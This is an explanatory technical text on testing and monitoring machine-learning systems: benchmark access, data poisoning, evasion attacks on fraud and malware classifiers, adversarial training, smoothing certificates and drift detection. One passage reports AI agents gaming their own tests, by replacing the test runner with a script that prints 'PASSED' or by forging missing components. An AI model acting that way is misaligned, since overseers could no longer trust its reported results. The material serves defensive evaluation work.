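Outsiders should ask who can see a sealed set. OpenAI, for example, paid for and owns 300 of the questions in FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch withheld so it could test models independently. Epoch admitted that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about this arrangement. Access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the questions, but a reader comparing its models with a competitor's would want to know that it had access. SWE-bench Pro also has a private subset, which Scale Labs says comes from start-ups' unpublished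 code.

Sealed questions still need replacing, since every run reveals a little about them. The city could replace 100 of its 400 questions every three months, so that none stays in use for more than a year. It could also replace a question at once if a new law changes its answer. New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the city should run the same version of the chatbot on both the outgoing and the incoming questions to avoid mistaking a difference in difficulty for a change in the chatbot.

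The insurer receives new claims every month, so it can test each new model on recent claims before adding them to the training data, as long as investigators have had time to close the cases. Benchmark developers have a harder time replacing test items. Chen and colleagues note that continuously updated programming benchmarks are small and cover a limited range of faults.

### Tampering with the test

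An attacker who can change the test data can make a poisoned model pass. Suppose the insurer's test data contain 200 frauds, and a bribed clerk relabels 40 of them, all from one ring, as honest. The clerk does the same to the ring's claims in the training data, so the model learns to let them through. If the model catches 120 of the 160 claims still labeled as fraud, the insurer reports a detection rate of 75%, but the true rate is 120 of 200, or 60%. A clerk who changes the labels before the insurer splits the data into training and test sets doesn't need access to the test set, because the split will put some of the false labels there.

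For the validation stage, NSA recommends checking the data's integrity and running adversarial tests. Signing the test set, as with the monthly claims file, prevents later changes. The insurer should also keep anyone who can edit training labels from editing test labels.

Investigators have to check the original case files to find labels that were already false when someone signed them. Re-checking only the claims where the model's output differs from the recorded label would be quicker but would find none of these, because the poisoned model's output matches the clerk's false labels. A random sample of 500 of the 10,000 test claims has an 87% chance of including at least one of the 40 with false labels.

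An AI agent can also interfere with its own test if the scoring program runs on the computer where the agent worked. Dan and colleagues showed that a program could get full marks on the original SWE-bench Pro without changing any of the project's code, by replacing the software that ran the tests with a script that printed "PASSED". Some real agents forged a component they needed but could not download, and their work passed the tests on their own computer. The researchers now transfer only the agent's changes to the project into a clean copy of the system and run the tests there. Those forgeries failed in the clean copy. Someone still has to inspect the changes, because they can include a forged component.

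## Testing for evasion and detecting it in use

Even if its test data are correct and well guarded, the insurer still has to test how the classifier does against people who are trying to fool it. It has to decide which alterations to include, then alter test claims as a fraudster would and score the classifier again.

### Which changes an attacker can make

Let x be an input, y its right label and f the model. P(x) is the set of permitted inputs, meaning every version of x that the attacker could submit in its place. The loss L is a number that rises as the model gives less weight to the right label. Evasion is the search for

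the x′ in P(x) that maximises L( f(x′), y ).

The attack succeeds if the model gives x′ a wrong label.

Suppose the insurer's model gives a staged collision a fraud score of 0.81, and the insurer investigates every claim above 0.5. The fraud ring splits the repair bill in two, which lowers the score to 0.62, and then uses a different garage, which lowers it to 0.44, so the attack succeeds. Claiming 50 instead of 4,000 would also lower the score, but the ring would gain little, so the insurer can leave that change out of P(x).

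For images, researchers usually define P(x) by limiting the size of the change. CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used in the backdoor experiments, stores each picture as 3,072 brightness values. One common rule lets the attacker change each value by at most 8 of its 255 steps. Another limits the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Both rules are easy to compute and keep the picture looking the same to a person, but they leave out much of what real attackers do, such as cropping or blurring a phishing page.

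For program files, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether an attacker could make it. An Android malware detector typically turns an app into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. An attacker can't freely switch these features on or off, because removing a permission may stop the malware from working, and an arbitrary list of features may not correspond to any working app. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) apply four conditions from earlier research. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the app must still do what it did before, it must look plausible, and the change must survive the detector's processing of the file. They allow the attacker only to add harmless code taken from other apps.

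Financial records have rules of their own. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, point out that a borrower can choose the amount and term of a loan but cannot edit a credit bureau's records. The fields also have to agree with each other. A borrower who changes the loan amount A also changes the monthly instalment, which is

A × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1),

where r is the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A lender can reject a record that breaks this formula without running the model at all. Similarly, the insurer's customers choose the garage and the wording of the claim, but not the policy's start date, and the parts, labour and tax have to add up to the total.

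Zeng and colleagues showed how much these rules matter by attacking the same neural network in several ways. On a set of Lending Club loans, they first allowed small changes to any field and then discarded the invalid records. Nearly all the altered records were impossible, leaving an average of 3.7 valid records whose classification had changed. They then ran the attack again, but corrected the instalment after every step and allowed changes only to fields that a borrower controls. This produced an average of 2,832.3 such records, out of about 26,800 test loans.

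The next table gives the network's PR-AUC, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it ranks bad cases above good ones. A random ranking has a PR-AUC of about the share of bad cases, which is 0.2 for the loans.

| Dataset | No attack | Attack on any field | Valid records, attacker's own fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 |

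The unrestricted attack makes both payment models look far weaker than they are. On the online payments, this is mainly because it alters fields that a real fraudster cannot change. On the simulated payments, it is mainly because the attack produces invalid records. Requiring valid records alone raised the score from 0.005 to 0.440. The loan model really is weak, because it relies on fields that borrowers fill in themselves. The insurer can reduce its own exposure by giving more weight to information that claimants don't control.

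These figures still come from an attack of only ten steps, and its limit on each change does not reflect what the change would cost a fraudster. Many studies are less realistic. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that use tables of data, found that only 33 of 53 studies considered which fields an attacker could change.

### Measuring robustness

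Anyone reporting a robustness score needs to state what the attacker can change, what they know about the model, and what result they want. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which small change to an input raises the loss fastest. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Developers should report it beside ordinary accuracy, because a model with high ordinary accuracy can have a robust accuracy of zero. On the leaderboard of RobustBench, a project that compares defended image classifiers, an ordinarily trained model correctly classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 images without an attack and 0.00% with one.

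A better attack may succeed where a weaker one failed, so measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low. If each team chose its own attack, a weak attack would produce a good score. RobustBench therefore tests every model with AutoAttack, a suite of four white-box and black-box attacks that needs no tuning.

Under the rule of 8 steps per value, a well-known defended model from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44% on CIFAR-10, and the best model in late 2020 had 66%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard and found that the best had 75% in July 2026. The newest model dated from 2024, so the public record has hardly changed since then. The table shows the most robust model under each rule, next to the best ordinary accuracy any model has achieved on the same images.

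| Images | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | total size 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 8 steps per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 4 steps per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Papers on robustness rarely include the last column, and Bunzel argues that a buyer needs it to judge how much accuracy is lost by using a defence. Part of the gap exists because the best ordinary models have better designs. When he compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss of ordinary accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the images and the rule. About half of those pairs were only approximate matches, and the range for the exact matches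 was 4.0 to 14.0 points. Even a half-point loss would mean 60 more mistakes for the insurer in a month of 12,000 claims.

A score also applies only to the rule used to produce it. *Auto-ART* (2026) scored ten CIFAR-10 models on the worst of several kinds of change and reports an average gap of 23.5 points.

Malware researchers usually measure the share of malware a detector catches, but they also need to limit false alarms, because a detector that flagged every app would be impossible to evade and useless. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes a contest at a 2025 security conference that handled this well. Detectors qualified only if they flagged at most 1% of 5,000 harmless apps. The organisers then measured how much malware each detector caught when an attacker could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features, and ranked the detectors by how much they caught at 100 features.

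DeepTrust won, beating the next-best entry by up to 266% in that test. This is a relative gain, and a detector can triple a low detection rate yet still miss most attacks. The insurer should report absolute figures in the same form, such as "catches 75% of frauds ordinarily and 45% when the claimant can change three fields, while flagging 1% of honest claims".

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on inputs altered to fool it. Formally, the developer looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average, over all training examples, of

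the largest L( f_θ(x′), y ) for any x′ in P(x).

For each small batch of examples, the program searches for the most damaging permitted change to each example, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered versions. Because the parameters keep changing, it has to repeat the search throughout training. With three search steps per example, training takes roughly four times as much computation.

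*REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detectors, calls adversarial training one of the few defences that has consistently worked in experiments. Zeng and colleagues' results support this. Under the realistic attack, adversarial training raised their network's PR-AUC from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loans, from 0.412 to 0.453 on the online payments and from 0.501 to 0.577 on the simulated payments. But they trained and tested the network on the same family of attack, with the same limit on the size of changes, so a different attack might do more damage. The loan score also calls for caution, because it is slightly higher than the undefended network's score with no attack.

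The developer also has to adapt the search to the data. App features are either present or absent, so the program cannot change them gradually. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues had it switch the features with the largest effect on the loss, up to a set number, and only where the app would still work. With the best settings, the network caught almost three times as much malware as an ordinary one when the attacker could change 100 features. It wrongly flagged less than 2% of harmless apps, but the researchers had relaxed the contest's 1% limit for this experiment. With some heavier settings, the network caught less than half of the unaltered malware.

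Adversarial training protects only against changes like those in P(x). If the attacker can only add things, a developer can do better by building a model whose score additions cannot lower. Herzog and colleagues designed such a detector, called MalSets. It turns each of an app's features into a list of numbers, keeps the highest number in each position, and adds these up using weights that are never negative. A new feature can raise the highest numbers or leave them as they are, so

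score(S ∪ o) ≥ score(S),

where S is the app's own features and o is whatever the attacker adds.

The researchers tested MalSets on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, and none of five attacks evaded it, including one by an attacker with full knowledge of the model. The formula guarantees this result for any attack of the kind tested, but not for attacks that remove or disguise features, which the study left out.

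The drawback is that harmless features can never count in an app's favour. This cost an earlier detector of this type about 13% of its detection rate, although Herzog and colleagues report that MalSets performs as well as the best ordinary detectors. If the insurer used a model like this, the phrase "courtesy wash included" would not help the ring, whether the ring had planted it in the training data or discovered it by luck. But a police report that confirmed an accident couldn't lower the score either, and the ring could still leave out a suspicious detail.

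### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing guarantees that a small change to an image cannot change the label it receives. The defender makes thousands of copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most frequent label. This works because a small change to the image barely alters the range of noisy copies.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the top label. No change with a total size below

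R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it.

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the model labels 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies "bird". The defender can then be 99.9% confident that the model would label at least 90% of all possible noisy copies "bird". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

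The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between "bird" and the other labels, because with any other shape the attacker has to move the picture at least as far to tie the vote. If 90% of the noise falls on the bird side of a flat boundary, the picture lies 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from it. An attacker who moves the picture straight towards the boundary has to cover that whole distance before the vote is tied.

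Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of 0.64 is only about 3 of 255 steps per value. The leaderboard's rule of 8 steps per value allows changes with a total size of up to 1.74, so this certificate doesn't cover all of them. Even if all 10,000 copies got the same label, the radius would be only about 1.6. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise, which lowers p. The defender also has to run the model 10,000 times for each picture.

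The certificate shows that the answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If the model labels a plane as a bird, it will give the same wrong label anywhere within the radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images with both the right label and a large enough radius. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If a smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 50% and gets 65% right under attack, its true robust accuracy is between 50% and 65%.

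The insurer can add noise to a repair bill but not to the name of a garage. Versions of the method for text randomly delete or replace words instead, and their guarantee covers only a limited number of changed words.

### Watching for evasion in live traffic

No defence stops every attack, so the insurer also has to look for evasion among the claims it receives. At the rates measured on its test data, a month of 12,000 claims contains 240 fraudulent ones. The classifier flags 180 of them along with 120 honest claims, and the other 60 get through. Each extra check should find some of those 60 without overloading the investigators, who need about two hours per claim.

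**Unusual inputs.** A program can measure how far a claim lies from the training data and flag, say, any repair bill more than three standard deviations from the average. If it flags 1% of honest claims, staff will have about 118 more claims to check each month, which is 235 hours of work, and owners of rare cars will wait longer for their money. Some unusual claims will result from drift rather than an attack.

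Evasion aims to make a fraud look like an honest claim, so a patient fraudster stays within the normal range. Zeng and colleagues tested a related defence, which cut extreme values back to three standard deviations before running the model. Under attack, it made no difference on the loans, and the network did worse on both kinds of payments than with no defence. A fraud ring can also file slightly odder claims each month, so that retraining gradually widens the range the program treats as normal. The insurer should therefore compare new claims with those from a fixed earlier period as well as with those from recent months.

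**Disagreement between models.** The insurer can run a second, differently built model and investigate any claim that one model flags and the other doesn't. If the models disagree on 3% of claims, the insurer would have 360 claims a month to investigate, more than the main classifier flags on its own.

The attacker now has to fool both models, which is only a little harder if they are alike. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that changes that fool one model will probably fool another that represents the data similarly. They also warn against averaging the models' scores, because the attacker then has a single number to lower. DeepTrust instead passes each app through a sequence of differently trained networks, only one of which produces the final answer.

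People often agree on how to label a picture when models disagree. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two adversarially trained models confidently gave different labels. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time, while each of the study's four models matched people's answers only about half the time.

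The two models in each pair always gave opposite answers, so their average had to be 50%, and that last result shows only that none of the four did better than the rest. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A human reviewer is therefore a better tie-breaker for such images than a third robust model. Investigators may not do as well with a carefully written claim.

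**Runs of near-identical queries.** An attacker without access to the model has to work by trial and error, which leaves a series of similar inputs. The insurer can look for claims that share most of their wording but differ in one or two fields, using the same comparison of five-word sequences that finds near-duplicates in test data. This can also flag honest customers who refile claims to correct a mistake and garages that reuse their descriptions. If one honest customer in 50 refiles, the program will flag about 235 pairs a month, which would take about 39 hours to review at perhaps ten minutes a pair.

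A patient fraud ring spreads its attempts over many months and policyholders, or experiments on an imitation of the classifier and sends the insurer only the finished claim. The insurer can slow the first approach. If its website shows immediately whether a claim needs investigation, one person can try 200 versions in an evening. If the website answers the next day and accepts only three versions per policy, 200 attempts require 67 policies, though honest customers also have to wait a day.

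The city's chatbot is harder to monitor this way because tenants who don't understand an answer naturally ask again in slightly different words. The city also sees only its own users, while the vendor can look for the same pattern across all its customers.

**Human review of a random sample.** All three automatic checks depend on the attacker doing something noticeable. Because this sample is random, the attacker can't keep a claim out of it by changing the claim.

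Suppose investigators check 200 of the 11,700 unflagged claims each month. They will find about one fraud on average, or about four if every fraudster learns to evade the classifier. If nothing has changed, four or more will turn up by chance in only about one month in 50, so finding that many is good reason to suspect a change. With total evasion, the chance of finding at least four is 57% each month, so this will probably happen within two months. The review takes 400 hours a month, nearly all of them spent on honest claims.

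If a patient fraud ring limits itself to five successful frauds a month, there is a 64% chance that investigators will draw at least one of them for review within a year. Someone then has to inspect the car or call the garage, because just rereading the paperwork that fooled the model won't help.

Many organisations prefer to review the cases their model is least certain about. Herzog and colleagues simulated an analyst who labelled the 400 least certain apps each month, out of about 4,700 on average, and used those labels to update each detector. Reviewing uncertain cases improves the model more per review than reviewing a random sample. It also catches attackers who stop as soon as the model classifies their app as harmless, since their apps sit close to the decision boundary. An attacker who keeps going until the model is confident will escape this kind of review. The insurer should split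 its reviews between uncertain claims and random ones, and use only the random ones to estimate how much fraud it misses.

### Why a defence needs an opponent

An attacker looks for the worst input in P(x), while a test with a fixed set of attacks tries only a few of the inputs. A defence can pass such a test by disrupting the attacks' search without correcting the model's mistakes. This is called gradient masking. The model's loss becomes so flat or jagged that its gradient no longer guides a white-box attack towards the mistakes, but another kind of search may still find them easily.

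The early leaderboard shows how misleading such tests can be. In late 2020, RobustBench listed four published defences with ordinary accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. AutoAttack had revealed these weaknesses without any special effort. The project's paper, *RobustBench*, reports that in a large study AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness scores that developers had originally published.

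Once developers know what is in a standard suite, they can also tailor their defences to it. RobustBench therefore invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, but does not require them because they take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. Automatic checks can help identify which defences need closer testing. *Auto-ART* reports that one such check detected 11 of 12 set-ups known to have gradient masking, although 12 cases are too few to establish its error rate.

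Herzog and colleagues followed good practice by adapting the strongest white-box attack to their own detector. The adapted attack needs about a thousandth of the computation of the usual version for neural networks. DeepTrust has had a less demanding test, in a contest where the attacker could query it without limit and see its confidence scores but knew little about its design. Its developers argue that attackers will struggle because they cannot tell which network produced the answer, but an attacker who knows the sequence of networks might be able to tell.

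For language models, too, defences that stopped fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapted to them, according to the review of earlier work in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

The insurer can run an adaptive test on a copy of its system. It gives someone who didn't build the defence the model, the rules of every automatic check and a written list of permitted changes. This tester spends two weeks altering the 150 test frauds that the classifier catches. A colleague confirms that each altered claim is possible and would still pay. An attempt counts as a success only if neither the classifier nor any check flags it.

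Suppose the classifier detects 150 of the 200 test frauds, or 75%, when there is no attack. A fixed list of 20 alterations gets 15 of those 150 past it, which lowers the detection rate to 67.5%. The tester gets 60 past it, which lowers the rate to 45%. The insurer should use the 45% figure for planning and record the tester's knowledge, time and permitted changes beside it. A more skilled tester, or one with another month, might push it lower.

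After the insurer improves the defence, the tester has to start again with knowledge of the new version, because replaying the 60 successful claims would show only whether the insurer had fixed those 60.

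## Measuring drift in a deployed system

An adaptive test shows how well the classifier resists a determined opponent during the weeks the test runs. Cars, customers and fraudsters keep changing afterwards, so the insurer has to continue measuring the classifier's performance while it is in use.

### Three kinds of drift

Let x be a claim and y its correct label, honest or fraudulent. P(x) describes how common each sort of claim is, P(y) how common fraud is, and P(y|x) how likely a claim with particular details is to be fraudulent. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines three kinds of drift by what changes and what stays the same. The table applies these definitions to the insurer.

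| Kind of drift | Changes | Stays the same | Example | Visible without fresh labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | P(x) | P(y\|x) | More customers drive electric cars, but a claim with given details is as likely to be fraudulent as before. | Yes |
| Label drift | P(y) | P(x\|y) | Fraud becomes more common in a recession, but frauds look like earlier frauds and honest claims like earlier honest ones. | Only indirectly |
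| Concept drift | P(y\|x) | P(x) | A new law changes what counts as fraud, and customers file the same claims as before. | No |

Real changes usually mix these pure cases. Label drift, for example, also changes how likely fraud is for a claim with given details. If fraud doubles from 2% to 4% of claims, a claim whose details used to mean a 30% chance of fraud now has a 47% chance, but the classifier would still give it a score of 0.30.

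The insurer can sometimes estimate label drift from the classifier's outputs. In a normal month, the classifier flags 75% of the 240 frauds and about 1% of the honest claims, or 300 of 12,000 claims in total. If frauds and honest claims each look as they did before, those two rates still hold, so a month with 389 flags means that fraud has risen to about 3% of claims. But honest claims may instead have started to look suspicious, perhaps because garages raised their prices. Investigators can tell which happened by checking the flagged claims. About 69% of the 389 would be frauds in the first case and 46% in the second, compared with 60% of flagged claims in a normal month.

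Concept drift leaves no such trace, because the correct answers change while the inputs, and therefore the classifier's outputs, stay the same. Only someone who knows the current correct answers can detect it.

### From the reference period to the investigation

The insurer first needs a reference period to compare new claims with. It should choose one in which investigators confirmed that the classifier was working well, such as the month used for testing. Icy roads lead to different claims than summer holidays do, so the insurer also needs to compare new claims with those from the same month a year earlier.

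The insurer then monitors inputs, outputs and outcomes. For inputs, it records the distribution of each field and how many values are missing or late. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical models in use, tracked missing and delayed data as signs that hospital staff had changed how they worked. For outputs, the insurer records the share of claims flagged and the spread of the scores.

Outcomes are the most useful of these and take the longest to arrive. If investigators need two months to close a case, the insurer learns in October how accurate the classifier was in August. The flagged claims show how many alarms were false. The random sample of unflagged claims, which the insurer already reviews for evasion, shows how many frauds the classifier missed. The insurer should also calculate these figures separately for groups such as electric cars, because a failure in a small group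 barely changes the overall figures.

Next come the thresholds. Looking into an alarm is worthwhile if

p × L > C,

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, L the loss from ignoring a real one and C the cost of looking. Suppose a harmful change would lower the detection rate from 75% to 65%. The classifier would miss 24 more frauds a month, and at 4,000 each this would cost 96,000. If checking an alarm takes 1,000 worth of staff time, it pays to check any alarm with more than about a 1% chance of being real. This argues for sensitive thresholds, but it assumes that staff still check the hundredth alarm as carefully as the first. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies of monitoring, list alert fatigue among the main problems that practitioners report.

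The insurer should find out what caused a change before it retrains. In the review's example, visits by younger users to a shopping site suddenly drop, and the statistical alarm looks the same for each of three possible causes. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the figures, the site can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, the model needs retraining. If someone has changed a data format, an engineer has to repair it.

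Retraining is the wrong response to a broken data feed. If the feed starts to report repair bills in another currency, a model retrained on those bills learns the wrong amounts, and it fails again when somebody fixes the feed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how much such a fix would improve the model's performance. The researchers take older data with known labels, reproduce both the change in the population and the fault in the data, and test the model on the result. In experiments on real datasets, treating the population change and the fault separately generally improved the estimates, although the researchers simulated the faults.

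### An index, a test and an error count

The population stability index measures how far one input has moved. The insurer sorts the input's values into groups and compares each group's share in the reference period, r, with its current share, c. The index is the sum over all groups of

(c − r) × ln(c/r).

Suppose the insurer sorts claims by the size of the repair bill.

| Repair bill | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to the index |
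|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over 5,000 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| All claims | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By convention, analysts look more closely when the index reaches 0.1 and treat a value above 0.2 or 0.25 as a large change. The index in this example is below 0.1 even though the share of large bills has risen by half. The effect on the number of mistakes depends on whether the classifier is less accurate on large bills than on others. If it gets 4% of large bills wrong and about 0.9% of the others, its mistakes rise from 180 to about 218 a month. If it is equally accurate on all bills, the shift adds no mistakes.

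The customary thresholds also ignore sample size. When the reference sample is large, chance alone produces an average index of about (g − 1)/n, where g is the number of groups and n is the number of new cases. With ten groups and 60 cases, this is 0.15, so a small hospital could get an alarm even when the input is stable. For an insurer with 12,000 claims a month, the effect of chance is negligible.

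A two-sample test does take sample size into account. It gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of bills below each possible amount in the two samples and takes the largest gap. With 12,000 claims in each sample, a gap of about 2.1 percentage points is significant at the 1% level, meaning that chance would produce a gap that large only once in 100 comparisons. The repair bills in the table have a gap of at least 10 points, nearly five times that threshold, even though the change is too small to trigger an alarm on the index.

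The two methods disagree because the test shows whether a change is real, while the index shows how big it is. With enough claims, the test will detect changes too small to matter. The index doesn't show whether chance could explain a change. The insurer can use both and investigate changes that are real and large.

Testing many inputs also produces more false alarms. Suppose the insurer tests 200 features of its claims every day, each at the 1% level. Even if nothing has changed, it can expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day, or about 60 a month. If it divides the 1% by 200 and tests each feature at the 0.005% level, it can expect one false alarm every 100 days, but the tests become less sensitive. With 400 new claims a day and a reference sample of 12,000, the gap needed for an alarm rises from about 8.3 to 11.7 points.

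The insurer can also test all the features together by training a second model to tell this month's claims from those of the reference period. If that model does better than guessing on claims it has not seen, the claims have changed. This test can detect new combinations of features, such as a garage that used to repair vans and now repairs only sports cars, even when each garage and each type of car accounts for the same share of claims as before.

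None of these methods would notice concept drift. Suppose the insurer also uses its classifier on claims by delivery drivers, where fraud is more common and the classifier is right 95% of the time. In 8% of these claims, the driver never told the insurer about the delivery work, which counts as fraud. A new law then obliges insurers to pay such claims, so the right answer changes from "fraudulent" to "honest". Drivers file the same claims as before, so the index is zero for every input, and the classifier flags as many claims as it always did. If it had been right on 95% of the affected claims as well, it is now right on only 5% of them, and its accuracy is

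0.92 × 95% + 0.08 × 5% = 87.8%.

An error-rate detector finds this because it uses labels. Guan and colleagues describe the basic rule, which is to raise an alarm when performance falls below its original level by more than a set margin. The insurer could set the margin at three standard errors, so that the alarm goes off when the error rate exceeds

e + 3 × √( e(1 − e)/n ),

where e is the original error rate and n the number of newly labelled claims. With e at 5% and 500 new labels, the limit is 7.9%. The error rate after the change in the law is 12.2%, so the detector is almost certain to raise an alarm on the first full batch. But if cases take two months to close, that batch arrives two months late. The investigators also have to apply the new law when they label the claims, or the detector will find nothing wrong.

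### Monitoring with few labels or none

Some methods try to tell harmful changes from harmless ones before any labels arrive. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents one called D3M, which looks for disagreement between slightly different versions of a model. All plausible versions agree when the training data leave little doubt about the answer, but they diverge on unfamiliar inputs, and the deployed model is then more likely to be wrong.

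D3M has three stages:

1. **Training.** The developer trains a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single one. The average of this range serves as the deployed model.
2. **Calibration.** The developer draws a sample of inputs from the same period as the training data, generates 5,000 alternative sets of answers, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed model. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how high the maximum normally gets.
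3. **Monitoring.** The developer does the same with a sample of new inputs and raises an alarm if the maximum is higher than in, say, 90% of the calibration rounds.

In the third stage, the developer no longer needs the training data, which helps hospitals that may not keep patients' records for this purpose.

The researchers tested D3M on three public datasets with new inputs on which the model was known to perform worse. One contains data on heart patients from different hospitals, another has new photographs collected in the same way as those in CIFAR-10, and the third has tissue slides from a hospital that did not supply training data. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm.

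| Number of new inputs | Heart patients | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With 200 inputs, D3M rarely misses a harmful change of this kind. With 50, its results vary widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for the heart patients. An older method, Detectron, did better on 50 heart patients (82%) and 50 photographs (83%), but it needs the original training data and must train models during monitoring. The D3M figures exclude runs with a false positive rate of 10% or more on unchanged data. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the training until they had ten acceptable runs, and a user would also have to check the false positive rate before relying on the method.

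They also used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data up to mid-2017 lost little or no accuracy in the half-years from 2018 to 2021, although the death rate varied between about 3% and 4.5%. On these harmless changes, D3M raised few false alarms at the 5% level, fewer than the methods they compared it with. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more patients over 85. The model became clearly worse, and D3M and all the other methods detected the decline.

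The hospital data are better evidence that D3M resists false alarms than that it detects harmful changes. A change from patients under 52 to patients over 85 would be obvious from their ages, and the data contained no subtle harmful change to test D3M on. D3M's mathematical guarantee also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, so it does not cover concept drift. After the change in the law on delivery drivers, all versions of the insurer's model would agree with one another as much as before, so D3M would raise no alarm.

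A few labels remove much of this uncertainty. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines predicted labels for all inputs with true labels for a small sample. Suppose a classifier's scores imply an error rate of 1.5% on this month's claims. Investigators check a random 400 claims, for which the scores imply eight mistakes, and find 14. The scores underestimated the error rate by 6 in 400, or 1.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 3%. The sample alone would have given a higher estimate, 3.5%, because it happened to contain more difficult claims than usual.

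The paper also tests the method on language models, with another language model grading the answers. The city could do the same by having a model grade all the chatbot's answers and a housing officer grade a random sample of them. The officer's grades would show how far to trust the model's grades.

Buyers of monitoring software should ask how the vendor tested it. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) found in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that 45 of 78 sources presenting a monitoring approach or tool give no formal evaluation, and only nine report a formal evaluation from live use.

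### How fast models decay

Malware detectors can decay quickly, because malware authors change their programs to avoid detection and ordinary apps change too. *Moirae* (2026) tested several detectors trained on Android apps from 2011 to 2016. The accuracy of one, CL-Malware, fell from 92.46% on apps from 2017 to 61.50% on apps from 2021. *MARD* (2026) reports 71.43% for the same detector on apps from 2021. Both papers propose rival methods, and both found a large drop, but the ten-point difference between their 2021 figures shows how much the measured decay depends on the choice of apps and the set-up.

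For *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They tested six types of detector on apps from the same period as the training data, from the near future and from the far future. When the detectors used features taken from an app's files, their F1 scores were around 90% for the same period, 39% to 44% for the near future and 28% to 36% for the far future. Scores varied widely within each test, with standard deviations of about 30 points for the near future.

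Those figures probably overstate the decay a careful company would see. The researchers took their list of features only from 2013 apps, so the detectors could not use any permission or function that appeared later. F1 also depends on where a detector draws the line between malware and harmless apps. AUROC, which depends only on how well a detector ranks the apps, fell much less, from 97% or 98% to between 80% and 85% in the far future. The detectors could still rank apps fairly well, so moving the line might recover part of the loss in F1.

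Moving it requires fresh labels, which are scarce. *DRMD* (2025) cites older estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's store, while an average company can review about 80 by hand.

Clinical models usually decay more slowly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* predicted deaths in Hong Kong's intensive care units in 2018. A model trained on patients from 2008 had an AUROC of 0.852, slightly below the 0.878 of a model trained on patients from 2017. The best model used data from 2013. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million Maryland hospital records from 2016 to 2018, in which models stayed useful for more than a year and then gradually declined.

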